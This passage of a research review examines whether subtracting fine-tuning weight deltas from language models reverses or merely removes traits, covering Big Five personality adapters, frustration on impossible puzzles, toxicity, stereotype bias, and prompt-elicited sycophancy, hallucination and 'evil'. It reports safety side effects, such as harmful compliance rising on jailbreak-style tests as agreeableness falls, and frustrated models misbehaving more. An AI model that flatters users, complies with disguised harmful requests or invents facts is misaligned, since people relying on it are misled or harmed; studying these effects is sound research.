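The ceiling accounts for some of the even part. Even if subtracting the low delta had raised openness to the maximum of 5, the even part would have been −0.71. The other −0.78 arises because the score was 3.44 instead of 5.

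### A drop common to both subtractions

A simple explanation for the pattern is that subtracting any of these deltas lowers the score. The trait has a separate effect, which lowers the score further when a high delta is subtracted and partly offsets the drop when a low delta is subtracted.

The size of each effect can be estimated from the two subtractions for a trait. Their average change gives the drop they have in common, and half the gap between them gives the part that depends on the pole. This assumes that the general drop is the same for both poles and that the trait effect is equally strong in each direction. The last column of the table below compares the gap with the one that direct training produced:

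$$\frac{s(\theta_{\text{start}} - \tau_{\text{low}}) - s(\theta_{\text{start}} - \tau_{\text{high}})}{s(\theta_{\text{start}} + \tau_{\text{high}}) - s(\theta_{\text{start}} + \tau_{\text{low}})}$$

This two-pole ratio would be 1 if both subtractions were full mirrors. Anything that lowers both subtracted scores equally cancels out of it.

| Trait | Common change | Part that depends on the pole | Two-pole ratio |
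|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −1.38 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.66 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness | −1.14 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | −1.05 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The two-pole ratios average about 0.32, far below the mirror ratios for the high deltas alone. For openness, the common drop accounts for 1.38 of the 1.96 points that looked like a reversal. For neuroticism, it accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall. The pole matters most for extraversion, where nearly half of the fall depends on it. The gap between the poles has the expected sign for all five traits, so the deltas probably contain some information about direction, as Sun and colleagues say.

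They attribute the side effects of subtraction to the shared component. They report cosines above 0.3 across the ten deltas, so even the deltas for high and low levels of the same trait point in partly similar directions. If two such deltas have equal norms and a cosine of 0.3, only 35% of each one's squared norm lies along the difference between them. If all ten have equal norms and every cosine is at least 0.3, then at least 37% of their squared norm, on average, lies along a single direction.

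Part of the common drop is consistent with a component that the deltas share and that acts linearly. Training for high neuroticism raised the score by 1.81 and training for low neuroticism lowered it by 0.37, so training raised it by 0.72 on average, possibly because dialogue written in a human voice sounds more emotional than the starting model. If this shared effect is linear, subtracting the two deltas should lower neuroticism by 0.72 on average. The actual average drop was 1.05. For extraversion, the same reasoning predicts a drop of 0.42, and the actual drop was 0.75.

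For the other three traits, this reasoning predicts the wrong direction. Training lowered agreeableness by an average of 1.23 points over the two poles, so subtraction should have raised it, but subtraction lowered it by an average of 1.14. Openness and conscientiousness also fell when they should have risen. The ceiling would limit the predicted rises, but it does not explain the falls. Something beyond a linear shared effect must have lowered these scores, such as curvature, damage to the model or a problem with the scoring.

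### Could disclaimers alone lower the scores?

The disclaimers in the subtracted models' answers, such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", may reflect the loss of conversational ability that Sun and colleagues suspect. But all ten training sets also taught the model to speak as a person, so subtracting what they share could have reversed that and might push the model toward speaking as a machine. If either explanation is right, disclaimers should appear after subtracting either pole of a trait, but only the first implies that the model would also get worse at unrelated tasks.

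In either case, disclaimers can distort the scores. For example, subtraction might leave the model's extraversion at 2.80 but replace half its answers with disclaimers. If the scorer gave each disclaimer a 1, the average would fall to 1.90, slightly below the 1.95 of the model trained on introverted dialogue. The mirror ratio would be 1.06, so the reversal would appear perfect even though the model's personality had not changed. Scoring disclaimers as a neutral 3 would raise the average to 2.90, and leaving them out would keep it at 2.80.

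Researchers have handled refusals and disclaimers differently. When role-playing models refused to answer an ordinary questionnaire, Wang and colleagues counted the refusals as neutral. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) uses a separate category, for replies that can't be scored, when a model cites being an AI and declines to answer. The scoring instructions in *Personality Vector* offered only numbers from 1 to 5, and the paper does not report which number GPT-4o gave to a disclaimer.

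Neutral scores for disclaimers cannot by themselves explain the published averages. If disclaimers had scored 3 and all other answers had kept their original scores, each average would lie between 3 and the starting model's score. Subtracting the high deltas moved all five averages outside that range. Openness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 2.28, and neutral disclaimers could not have taken it below 3. Either GPT-4o gave disclaimers low scores or the remaining answers changed too.

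Neutral disclaimers fit the low deltas much better. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness moved from above 3 toward 3, and extraversion changed little. Neuroticism is the exception, but a low score there would not be surprising, because a claim to have no feelings is easy to read as a denial of anxiety.

Disclaimers that always scored 1 could explain every result, but only if they were very common. If nothing else changed, about 81% of answers would have to be disclaimers to lower extraversion from 2.80 to 1.35 after subtracting the high-extraversion delta, compared with only about 3% after subtracting the low one. The corresponding shares for the high and low deltas would be 81% and 52% for neuroticism, and 60% and 25% for openness. Disclaimers would therefore have to be much more common after subtracting high deltas than low ones. This is possible, since extraverted dialogue may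 be especially rich in the human chatter that subtraction removes. A real shift toward introversion combined with fewer disclaimers would give the same averages.

Results from Wang and colleagues give some idea of how unusual such rates would be. They counted how often models playing fictional characters broke role, for instance by saying they were AIs. The rate was 0.1% for GPT-4, 0.3% for Llama-2-Chat 13B and 14.5% for the worst model they tested. *Personality Vector* doesn't report this count for the subtracted models or the starting model, which may have produced some disclaimers of its own.

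Sun and colleagues' interview prompt told the models to imagine being a real person rather than a language model. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) used a similar instruction to avoid scripted replies about being an AI, and in its final experiments only Llama 2 still refused to answer, on two items. A model that keeps mentioning that it is an AI under such a prompt is not following its instructions, so the disclaimers suggest that subtraction changed more than the trait.

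GPT-4o and the human raters agreed closely, but this does not show how either scored the disclaimers. The raters used the same annotation process as GPT-4o, so both may have given low scores to a reply that expressed no personality. Sun and colleagues also do not say whether any of the 400 replies came from subtracted models.

Another weakness of interviews is that a model's description of itself may not match its behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared self-descriptions with 2,500 samples of open-ended behavior. For the trait of responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, even though the judges and the people agreed fairly well with each other. With an AI scorer, a change in self-description could therefore appear to be matched by a change in behavior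 that human readers would barely notice.

### Checks that stop at positive scales

*Personality Vector* includes tests that could have helped distinguish a reversed personality from a damaged model, but it reports no results from them for subtraction. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, performance stayed stable when Sun and colleagues added a single delta at scales from 0.1 to 2.0. That stability is weak evidence of how the model would perform with a delta subtracted.

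They also asked models to introduce themselves in 300 words and counted features of the language, such as positive tone and words about affiliation. This measure does not depend on how GPT-4o treats disclaimers, although disclaimers would still affect the word counts. The results cover added deltas and combinations of several traits, but not subtracted deltas.

In the appendix, Sun and colleagues repeat two of the experiments, changing the strength of one trait and combining several, on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They do not repeat subtraction, so all ten subtraction results come from one model at one scale. They ran each experiment five times but give no spread for these scores, so the smaller differences, such as the 0.43-point fall in conscientiousness, are hard to judge. Counting the disclaimers and recalculating the average without them would be an easy next step, since it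 requires only the saved interview replies.

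## Judged behaviour: inverted adapters beside adapters trained for the opposite pole

*Persona Cartography* contains the clearest case of subtraction working in both directions. Baines and colleagues trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each Big Five trait on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Sun and colleagues used, and inverted these adapters by multiplying their weight changes by negative numbers. Inverted amplifiers lowered their traits and inverted suppressors raised theirs, whereas none of Sun and colleagues' low deltas had raised a trait when inverted. For one behaviour, frustration, Baines and colleagues also compared the inverted adapters with adapters trained for the opposite pole and found similar effects.

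### A recipe with both poles in each pair

The recipe adapts one from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) for giving an assistant a lasting character. A researcher writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A separate teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the student (the model in training) answers the same prompts without any instructions. Direct preference optimization then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

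In the last stage, Maiya and colleagues had each trained model write 10,000 self-reflections, including Wikipedia-style biographies, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both speakers. They fine-tuned the model on this text and merged the weight changes from both rounds of training into one adapter.

*Persona Cartography* bases its constitutions on the definitions of the Big Five traits. Each one states that the assistant is high on one trait, is not low on it and does not vary on the other four. A suppressor's constitution swaps high and low. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, which describes a retraining of the ten adapters on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, notes that the two constitutions for a trait are mirror images, with the descriptions of what the assistant should and should not be like swapped.

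The main change concerned the rejected answers, which the teacher now wrote as well. Baines and colleagues found that this gave a cleaner direction, reduced correlations, and helped amplifiers and suppressors shift a trait in opposite directions. They report this as a practical finding, but the mathematics of preference training suggests a reason for it. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the training minimises

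$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to an answer, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical and the bracket is zero. The first step then moves the weights along

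$$g(y^+) - g(y^-)$$

where $g(y)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the answer $y$ more likely.

If the student writes the rejected answers, as in the original recipe, the amplifier's first step is $g(\text{high}) - g(\text{student})$ and the suppressor's is $g(\text{low}) - g(\text{student})$. Both steps push the model toward the teacher's vocabulary and formatting and away from the student's, so the two deltas share a component unrelated to the trait. If the teacher writes both answers, its style mostly cancels. If the rejected answer also shows the opposite pole, the two first steps are $g(\text{high}) - g(\text{low})$ and $g(\text{low}) - g(\text{high})$, which are exact negatives.

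The symmetry weakens after that because the two models' later training steps start from different weights. The self-reflection stage has no rejected answers, so a habit common to all the transcripts enters every adapter with the same sign. In the 134-adapter study that extends this work, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), that stage added a direction common to all adapters and weakened the opposition between poles.

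Two-sided pairs also change what subtraction demonstrates. A suppressor's training to reject neurotic answers includes those answers throughout, so negating it requires less extrapolation than negating a delta trained only on calm dialogue. However, a person or teacher model has to produce examples of both poles.

### Frustration on impossible puzzles

The comparison with adapters trained for the opposite pole uses a test from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026). They gave language models number puzzles that have no solution and rejected every answer. In the longest version, the user neutrally rejects seven attempts in a row. A judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 meant incoherent breakdown. A second judge rescored 260 replies, and its scores correlated at 0.79 with the first judge's.

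The average frustration score of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more), compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply that scored 6 included the line "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

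Baines and colleagues repeated the eight-turn test on the same model with their neuroticism adapters. The trained amplifier raised frustration and the trained suppressor lowered it. When inverted, each adapter had an effect similar to that of the other trained adapter. Both mirror ratios are therefore somewhere near 1, though "similar" is too imprecise to give exact values.

This is better evidence than the questionnaire results for three reasons. The judge rated what the model wrote while working on a task, whereas Sun and colleagues scored its answers to questions about itself. The inverted and trained adapters came from the same recipe and starting model. Gemma's average frustration is also near the middle of the scale, which leaves room for change in both directions.

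The most important reason is that the two inversions moved the score in opposite directions, with one subtraction calming the model and the other agitating it. If subtraction did some general harm to the model's personality, that could explain why Sun and colleagues' ten subtractions all lowered the trait score, but it cannot explain these opposite effects.

A reversal of the trait explains the two inversions more simply than the alternatives do. The inverted amplifier might have flattened Gemma's replies without making it composed, since a model with no emotional expression would also look calm. The inverted suppressor might have damaged the model, since the judge's scale treats incoherence as extreme frustration. For both alternatives to hold, inverting one adapter would have to flatten the model while inverting its counterpart damaged it, and both effects would have to resemble those of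 direct training.

A lower frustration score could still reflect only calmer wording. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) tests this possibility with adapters trained to reduce frustration. The researchers gave a base model and each adapter the same conversation histories and measured frustration and desperation with probes, which estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. Rejection raised the base model's two readings by 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations. Every adapter lowered both readings and reduced misbehaviour. One cut the rate of misbehaviour by 16.3 percentage points, from about 65%. Most of the improvement was general, because the adapters also reduced misbehaviour after neutral conversations.

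Soligo and colleagues likewise found that preference training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers suppressed Gemma's internal signs of negative emotion as well as the visible ones. The training cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% across their tests. All of these adapters were trained toward calm and then added. Running the same probes on an inverted neuroticism amplifier would show whether subtraction suppresses the internal signs as much.

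### Openness and neuroticism at negative scales

On Llama, Baines and colleagues varied the scales of the openness and neuroticism amplifiers together, from negative to positive, and had a judge rate the replies. The two traits changed relatively independently, and negative scales lowered them. To invert an adapter, they multiplied the full weight change by a negative scale, so the double sign flip described earlier cannot have affected the results.

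These tests do not show how closely an inverted adapter matches one trained for the opposite pole. Baines and colleagues note that negative scales in this experiment use an inverted amplifier, not the corresponding suppressor, so the results show the effect of subtraction without a trained opposite for comparison. Openness also has about three times as much room to fall as to rise, which makes unequal changes at positive and negative scales hard to interpret. They describe a comparison with the trained opposite only for neuroticism, in both directions on Gemma, and for frustration. For the other four traits, the evidence shows only that negative scales move the score in the expected direction.

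*Persona Cartography* reports that adapters moved their traits "largely monotonically with scale" across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A monotonic curve can still be much flatter at negative scales than at positive ones. The evidence from models other than Llama is also limited to multiple-choice tests of personality and general knowledge, apart from the frustration experiment on Gemma.

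*OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) makes a related comparison on Qwen3.5-4B. The subtracted deltas were contrastive, each being the average of several adapters for one pole minus the average for the other. The researchers applied them at a scale of −2, which makes the weight change about twice the size of a single adapter's. They also trained one adapter for each low pole, using the constitutions from *Persona Cartography* but without the self-reflection stage. A judge rated replies to 24 prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. The table gives each fall in score as a percentage of the largest fall possible from the starting score.

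| Trait lowered | Trained for the low pole | Contrastive delta at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 21 | 26 |
| Agreeableness | 36 | 54 |
| Conscientiousness | 48 | 73 |
| Emotional stability | 26 | 57 |
| Openness | 23 | 50 |

Subtraction moved every trait 1.2 to 2.2 times as far as direct training did. Its weight change was also about twice as large, so the shifts in emotional stability and openness are roughly what we would expect if subtraction were about as effective as direct training for the same size of weight change. The shifts in the other three traits are somewhat smaller than that. With 24 prompts per model, small differences mean little.

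Larger scales also reduce capability. Baines and colleagues applied five adapters to Llama at once, one for each trait, at random scales, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy probably drops little when the scales add up to about 2 or less. Above that, losses are much more likely, though they depend on the adapters. Larger models appeared to lose much less accuracy.

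That limit of 2 does not apply to a single inverted adapter. If five perpendicular adapters of equal norm each have a scale of 0.4, their scales add up to 2, but together they move the weights only about 0.9 times as far as one adapter at full strength. A single adapter at −2 moves the weights twice as far as it would at full strength, so it could do damage that the five-adapter test would not predict.

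### Opposed weights that are not mirror images

The weights are consistent with the behavioural results. Each amplifier in *Persona Cartography* has a negative cosine with its suppressor, whereas Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 even between the two poles of one trait. For deltas of equal norm, a negative cosine means that the component that differs between the poles is larger than the component they share. Both groups started from the same Llama model, so the training recipe most likely explains the difference.

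A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, supports the same conclusion. The points were the ten adapters and the unmodified model. On each of the first four components, an amplifier and its suppressor lay on opposite sides of the unmodified model. Adapters from recipes without teacher-written pairs did not show this pattern.

The last component separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. If the adapters in each pair were exact mirrors, the unmodified model would lie halfway between them, and no component could separate it from all ten. Baines and colleagues suspected that the component might hold a bias from the recipe, and they tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along it, but the adapters lost their traits. The separation is weak evidence of such a bias, because ten perpendicular deltas of equal length would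 produce it too, without sharing any bias.

A cosine can also understate how similarly two adapters behave, because training from different random starting points leads to different weights. A Hugging Face page, persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, lists four neuroticism adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their average pairwise cosine is only about 0.12. An adapter trained from another seed to behave in exactly the opposite way might therefore have a cosine of only about −0.12 with the original, so a cosine far from −1 does not rule out nearly opposite behaviour.

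The actual cosine between these adapters and one trained to lower neuroticism was about +0.03. If the opposite adapter has the same shared component and a reversed trait part, then the shared component accounts for about 7.5% of each adapter's squared norm and the trait for about 4.5%:

$$\frac{0.12 + 0.03}{2} = 0.075, \qquad \frac{0.12 - 0.03}{2} = 0.045$$

The remaining 88% differs from seed to seed. So in these small adapters, the component that training reliably adds at both poles is larger than the trait component. The negative cosines in *Persona Cartography* imply that the trait component is larger in its adapters.

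Training Qwen on mirror-image constitutions produced deltas that were far from mirror images. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* reports angles between each trait's two opposite-pole adapters, ranging from 64.6 degrees for extraversion to 82.5 for neuroticism, even after subtracting the average of the larger collection of 134 adapters. The measurement ignores sign, so exact mirrors would be 0 degrees apart. Differences in random seed cannot explain the angles, because all ten retrained adapters began from the same random values. Neuroticism was closest to perpendicular, although it is the trait for which inversion matched direct training on Gemma. The two models may differ, or inversion may reproduce the behaviour of direct training with very different weights.

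### Side effects of the opposite

The control adapter was trained to leave all five traits alone, but it changed Gemma's frustration and Llama's rate of mistaken apologies. It changed the apology rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Baines and colleagues suggest that an instruction to stay unchanged may itself alter how the model responds, or that another part of the recipe may be responsible.

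The apology result matters for subtraction because inverting an adapter reverses the training recipe's effect as well as the trait's. In an invented example, the control adapter raises the rate of mistaken apologies by 18 percentage points and the agreeableness amplifier raises it by 20. If the effects simply add, agreeableness contributes only 2 of those 20 points. A trained suppressor keeps the recipe's effect and reverses only the trait's, so it should raise the rate by 16 points. Inverting the amplifier would lower the rate by 20. The mirror ratio would be −1.25, so subtraction and opposite-pole training would move the rate in opposite directions. A developer might welcome fewer mistaken apologies, but most of the reduction would come from reversing the recipe's effect.

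On frustration, the inverted amplifier and the trained suppressor should differ by twice the control's effect. They roughly matched, which suggests that the neuroticism part of the effect was much larger than the recipe's part. A good match on one behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a match on another, even with the same recipe.

Adapters trained for opposite poles can share side effects. Besides the Big Five, Baines and colleagues looked for traits that better describe how models vary. They had Llama answer a 72-item questionnaire at the end of each of 2,500 conversations, and from its answers they extracted four factors, including one they called initiative. An amplifier for initiative raised it. The suppressor was weaker and less targeted, and both adapters lowered another factor, epistemic caution. We can't predict from these results how inverting the amplifier would affect caution.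 Caution should rise if the effect comes from a shared component and is linear, but fall if any large change to the weights lowers it.

*OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* helps to tell these explanations apart for two other traits, because it applied each contrastive delta at both +2 and −2. Conscientiousness and openness each fell in all eight cases where the delta targeted a different trait, regardless of direction. If the effect were linear, reversing the sign would have turned some of those falls into rises, so this side effect belongs mostly to the even part of the response. Raising emotional stability lowered conscientiousness by 12% of the available room, and lowering emotional stability lowered it by 35%. Qwen starts near the top of the scale on both conscientiousness and openness, which limits any rise but would not cause a fall.

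Training for the opposite pole also has side effects. On Qwen, the adapter for low extraversion lowered extraversion by 21% of the available room but also raised emotional stability by 27%, possibly because the judge had trouble distinguishing a quiet reply from a calm one. A subtraction that matched this adapter perfectly would have the same side effect.

Agreeableness shows why this can matter for safety. On CoCoNot, a test of whether models refuse what they should, Baines and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose as agreeableness fell. If the rise comes from losing altruism and concern for others, a developer who lowers agreeableness to stop flattery would also remove part of the model's reason to refuse. A more exact inversion would not prevent this, because the problem is the choice of trait.

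On WildJailbreak, which mixes disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, the agreeableness amplifier made the model comply less often with the harmful requests but refuse more of the harmless ones. No single adapter reduced harmful compliance while keeping refusals of harmless requests low, but adding the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers together reduced harmful compliance with little increase in those refusals.

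## Subtracting toxicity, sycophancy and "evil": removal or reversal?

Developers who subtract a trait usually want to remove it, so much of the evidence concerns unwanted traits such as toxicity, prejudice, flattery and malice. Subtraction nearly always lowers the score for these traits, often by a lot. On a scale that ends at zero, a low score could mean either removal or reversal. A scale with a neutral midpoint is more useful because reversal would push the score past it.

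### Toxic comments in GPT-2

In the best-known early experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights. They had each model write 1,000 texts and scored them with a classifier. Each text began with "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic output more likely.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on ordinary text |
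|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic delta subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random change of equal size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Random changes to the weights left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depends on the direction of the delta. Gradient ascent, the backwards training described earlier, removed toxicity only by destroying the model, whereas subtracting the delta left the model able to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

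Subtraction also did better than training on non-toxic comments, with a mirror ratio of 1.33. But the difference is only 10 toxic texts in 1,000 (8 against 18), or about two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. Ilharco and colleagues also adjusted the size of the subtraction, using the largest scale, up to full strength, that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the starting model's. The model trained on non-toxic comments exceeded that limit.

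The toxicity measure does not distinguish polite speech from ordinary speech, so even a much larger lead over direct training would not show that subtraction had made the model polite. Direct training was also a weak baseline. More than 95% of the starting model's outputs were already non-toxic, so training on ordinary comments changed it little. Training on toxic comments changed it far more, which gave subtraction a large change to reverse.

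The shared component may have helped too. Both training sets consist of online comments, which probably contain more abuse than most text. Training on the non-toxic comments still makes the model write more like a commenter, whereas subtracting the toxic delta makes it write less like one. Subtracting the non-toxic delta would test this. If toxicity fell again, part of the benefit would come from avoiding the style of online comments.

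The effect was weaker in smaller models. Subtraction lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, a random change lowered the share to 3.2%, and the difference between 25 and 32 toxic texts could easily be chance.

### Stereotypes and the neutral point

Social bias is a better test of reversal, because a model can favour either stereotypes or statements that contradict them. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark pairs a stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one and measures how often the model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and a lower score means the model favours anti-stereotypes. A model that chose at random would also score about 0.5, so damage alone could bring a biased model close to neutral but should not take its score far below 0.5.

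In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four of Meta's open models, three sizes of OPT and one of LLaMA-2, on about 15,000 stereotypical sentences and offensive comments. They then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original weights.

| Model | Starting bias score | Delta subtracted at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 0.656 | 0.604 |
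| OPT 2.7B | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.681 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.667 | 0.588 |

At −1, the scores fell by 12% to 18% of their starting values. LLaMA-2 had the largest drop, which puts its final score near 0.55, still on the stereotypical side. OPT 1.3B's score for stereotypes about nationality crossed the neutral point, falling from 0.602 to 0.486, but a score only 0.014 below neutral is weak evidence of a reversal. OPT 2.7B became slightly more biased on disability, with its score rising from 0.723 to 0.754.

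A larger scale might have taken the overall scores past 0.5, but the models were already getting worse. At a scale of −1, LLaMA-2's accuracy on commonsense reasoning fell from 59.2% to 52.4%, and some of its output avoided prejudice by drifting off topic. When Dige and colleagues asked it to continue a sentence about Sikh communities, it wrote about the 1911 census of England and Wales. Another edited LLaMA-2 sample began with the beliefs of Christian Identity, a racist movement, and continued with a description of Ford pickup trucks.

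Training directly on anti-stereotypes can take a model past neutral. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) used such training as a baseline. On StereoSet, a stereotype benchmark where 50 is neutral, the training moved Mistral-7B from 65.2 to 47.6 without reducing its ability to choose meaningful sentences over irrelevant ones. Llama3-8B stopped at 55.2 there, but on the gender items in CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is also neutral, it fell from 60.3 to 40.1, a clear reversal.

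Liu and colleagues treat overshooting as a fault and call it bias polarity reversal. Their method trains a model to forget stereotypes and retain anti-stereotypes, and it swaps the two sets of examples if a score drops below 50. They did not subtract deltas, and their models differ from those of Dige and colleagues, so the two studies do not give a mirror ratio. The studies do show that these benchmarks can detect a reversal.

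Some measures don't show whether a bias has kept its original direction or reversed. Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024), in *Bias Vector*, subtracted stereotype deltas from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three older models that fill in missing words. They measured how strongly each model associated social groups with particular concepts and averaged the absolute values, so a reversed association counted as bias too.

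For RoBERTa, the average fell from 0.733 to 0.570 at a scale of −1 and to 0.272 at −10, then rose to 0.411 at −100. The rise might come from associations that had reversed and were growing stronger. It might also be noise from a damaged model, since the models' scores on other language tasks fell sharply at −100. The signed values would help distinguish these explanations.

### Resisting prompts for bad behaviour

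*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* tests subtraction on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which means inventing facts. When no prompt asked for these traits, the two starting models scored below 5 out of 100 for evil and sycophancy on the paper's questions, which left little to subtract. The researchers therefore used system prompts that elicit the traits. For each trait, they combined 20 questions with five such prompts and sampled ten replies to every combination. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

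Three kinds of delta were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The ordinary delta came from training a model on replies that showed the trait. The contrastive delta was the difference between a model trained that way and one trained on replies without the trait. The training-free delta required no fine-tuning.

To build a training-free delta, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it answered under prompts that induced or suppressed the trait. The average difference gives a direction $s$ for each layer. They then changed selected weight matrices by a small multiple of

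$$s\,q^{\top}$$

where $q$ combines the matrix's main input directions, with signs chosen to match the average input. For that input, adding the delta moves the layer's output along $s$, and subtracting it moves the output the opposite way.

The table gives the trait scores. All the subtraction results come from models under eliciting prompts.

| Model and trait | No eliciting prompt | Eliciting prompt | Ordinary delta subtracted | Contrastive delta subtracted | Training-free delta subtracted |
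|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 95.42 | 8.59 | 1.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.03 | 97.53 | 26.02 | 3.26 | 1.85 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.60 | 92.06 | 32.29 | 24.91 | 14.62 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 69.85 | 24.46 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.46 | 79.94 | 33.66 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.35 | 64.72 | 10.48 | 5.79 | 3.14 |

Subtraction counteracted most of the prompts' effect. On Llama, the ordinary delta undid about 91% of the rise in evil but only two-thirds of the rise in sycophancy. The remaining sycophancy score averaged 32.29 but varied widely between prompts (standard deviation 26.74). The researchers note that intermediate averages like this often combine prompts that reliably elicit the trait with others that hardly do. The edited Llama may therefore still flatter heavily under some prompts rather than a little under all of them.

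Without an eliciting prompt, both starting models already scored 0.00 for evil. A model could get that score by answering normally, refusing or being unusually kind, so a score near zero does not show that a model is virtuous.

The edited models might also have become less willing to follow the system prompts. Subtracting the training-free hallucination delta from Qwen lowered evil from 69.85 to 0.02, slightly further than subtracting the evil delta did, and lowered sycophancy from 64.72 to 6.61. The delta may contain a general readiness to adopt the bad behaviour a prompt demands. The Llama results support this explanation less, because subtracting the evil delta left hallucination at 93.79, so the model still followed the hallucination prompts. Testing a prompt for a harmless role, such as a pirate, would help to show whether subtraction removes the trait or the willingness to play a part.

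Testing subtraction on a model prompted to show a trait may also be a poor substitute for testing it on a model that has learned the trait thoroughly. Ilharco and colleagues found that, in image classification, subtraction removed less of an ability when fine-tuning had improved it only slightly. They conclude that a behaviour is harder to subtract if the model already shows it strongly, because more training on it gives a less clear direction. If so, a model that flatters users without any prompt may be harder to fix this way than one that flatters only when told to.

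### Damage that the trait score misses

For each method they tuned, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest trait score when adding the trait, among those with a coherence of at least 70. To subtract the trait, they reversed the sign without repeating the search. The contrastive deltas came from short training runs and needed large multipliers, 4 to 6 on Llama and 10 to 18 on Qwen, so their advantage over ordinary deltas could come partly from the size of the change.

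In two cases, subtracting a delta badly damaged the model. Before any change, Llama solved 77.10% of the mathematics word problems in GSM8K and Qwen solved 78.54%. Subtracting the contrastive hallucination delta cut Llama's score to 0.30%, but adding it was also harmful, lowering the score to 36.09%. Qwen's evil delta is a better example of a delta that can be added without much damage but not subtracted. Adding it left the score at 76.72%, while subtracting it reduced the score to 15.69%.

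Much of this damage did not show up in coherence ratings. With the evil delta subtracted, Qwen could no longer solve most of the mathematics problems, but its coherence was still 86.57, close to the starting model's 89.39. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU also fell by less than one point. Coherence did fall clearly in Llama's replies under hallucination prompts, from 90.74 to 65.15.

Subtracting the ordinary deltas one at a time did little harm. GSM8K scores fell by less than two points in every case, and coherence stayed between 80 and 99. Subtracting all three from Llama at once did much more harm. Its GSM8K score fell to 32.90%, and its hallucination score was 44.71, higher than the 26.02 after subtracting the hallucination delta alone. This fits the idea that the deltas share a component, because subtracting all three would remove it three times. Subtracting a pair of contrastive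 deltas, for evil and sycophancy, left Llama's GSM8K score at 76.88%, while subtracting the corresponding ordinary deltas lowered it to 67.02%.

Two models with nearly the same trait score can differ greatly in their other abilities. The study also tried Steer2Edit, a method that changes selected parts of the weights using a direction in the model's activity. When the researchers reversed it on Qwen, hallucination fell to 34.31, close to the 33.66 from subtracting an ordinary delta. But the Steer2Edit model had a coherence of 0.09 out of 100 and solved 0.80% of the mathematics problems, compared with 94.73 and 76.72% for the ordinary delta. Reversing a plain steering vector, which changes the activity but not the weights, did less damage but was much weaker on Llama, where sycophancy remained at 53.65.

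### Small changes on other tests

The researchers also tried the training-free deltas on tests unrelated to the questions used to build them. Of these, Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment, comes closest to measuring virtue. Subtracting the evil delta raised Llama's score from 50.06 to 55.48 and Qwen's from 48.74 to 53.29, while adding it lowered both scores. This is some evidence that subtraction does more than make a model ignore an evil prompt. But the gains are small, and a model can recognise a moral choice without behaving better in a conversation.

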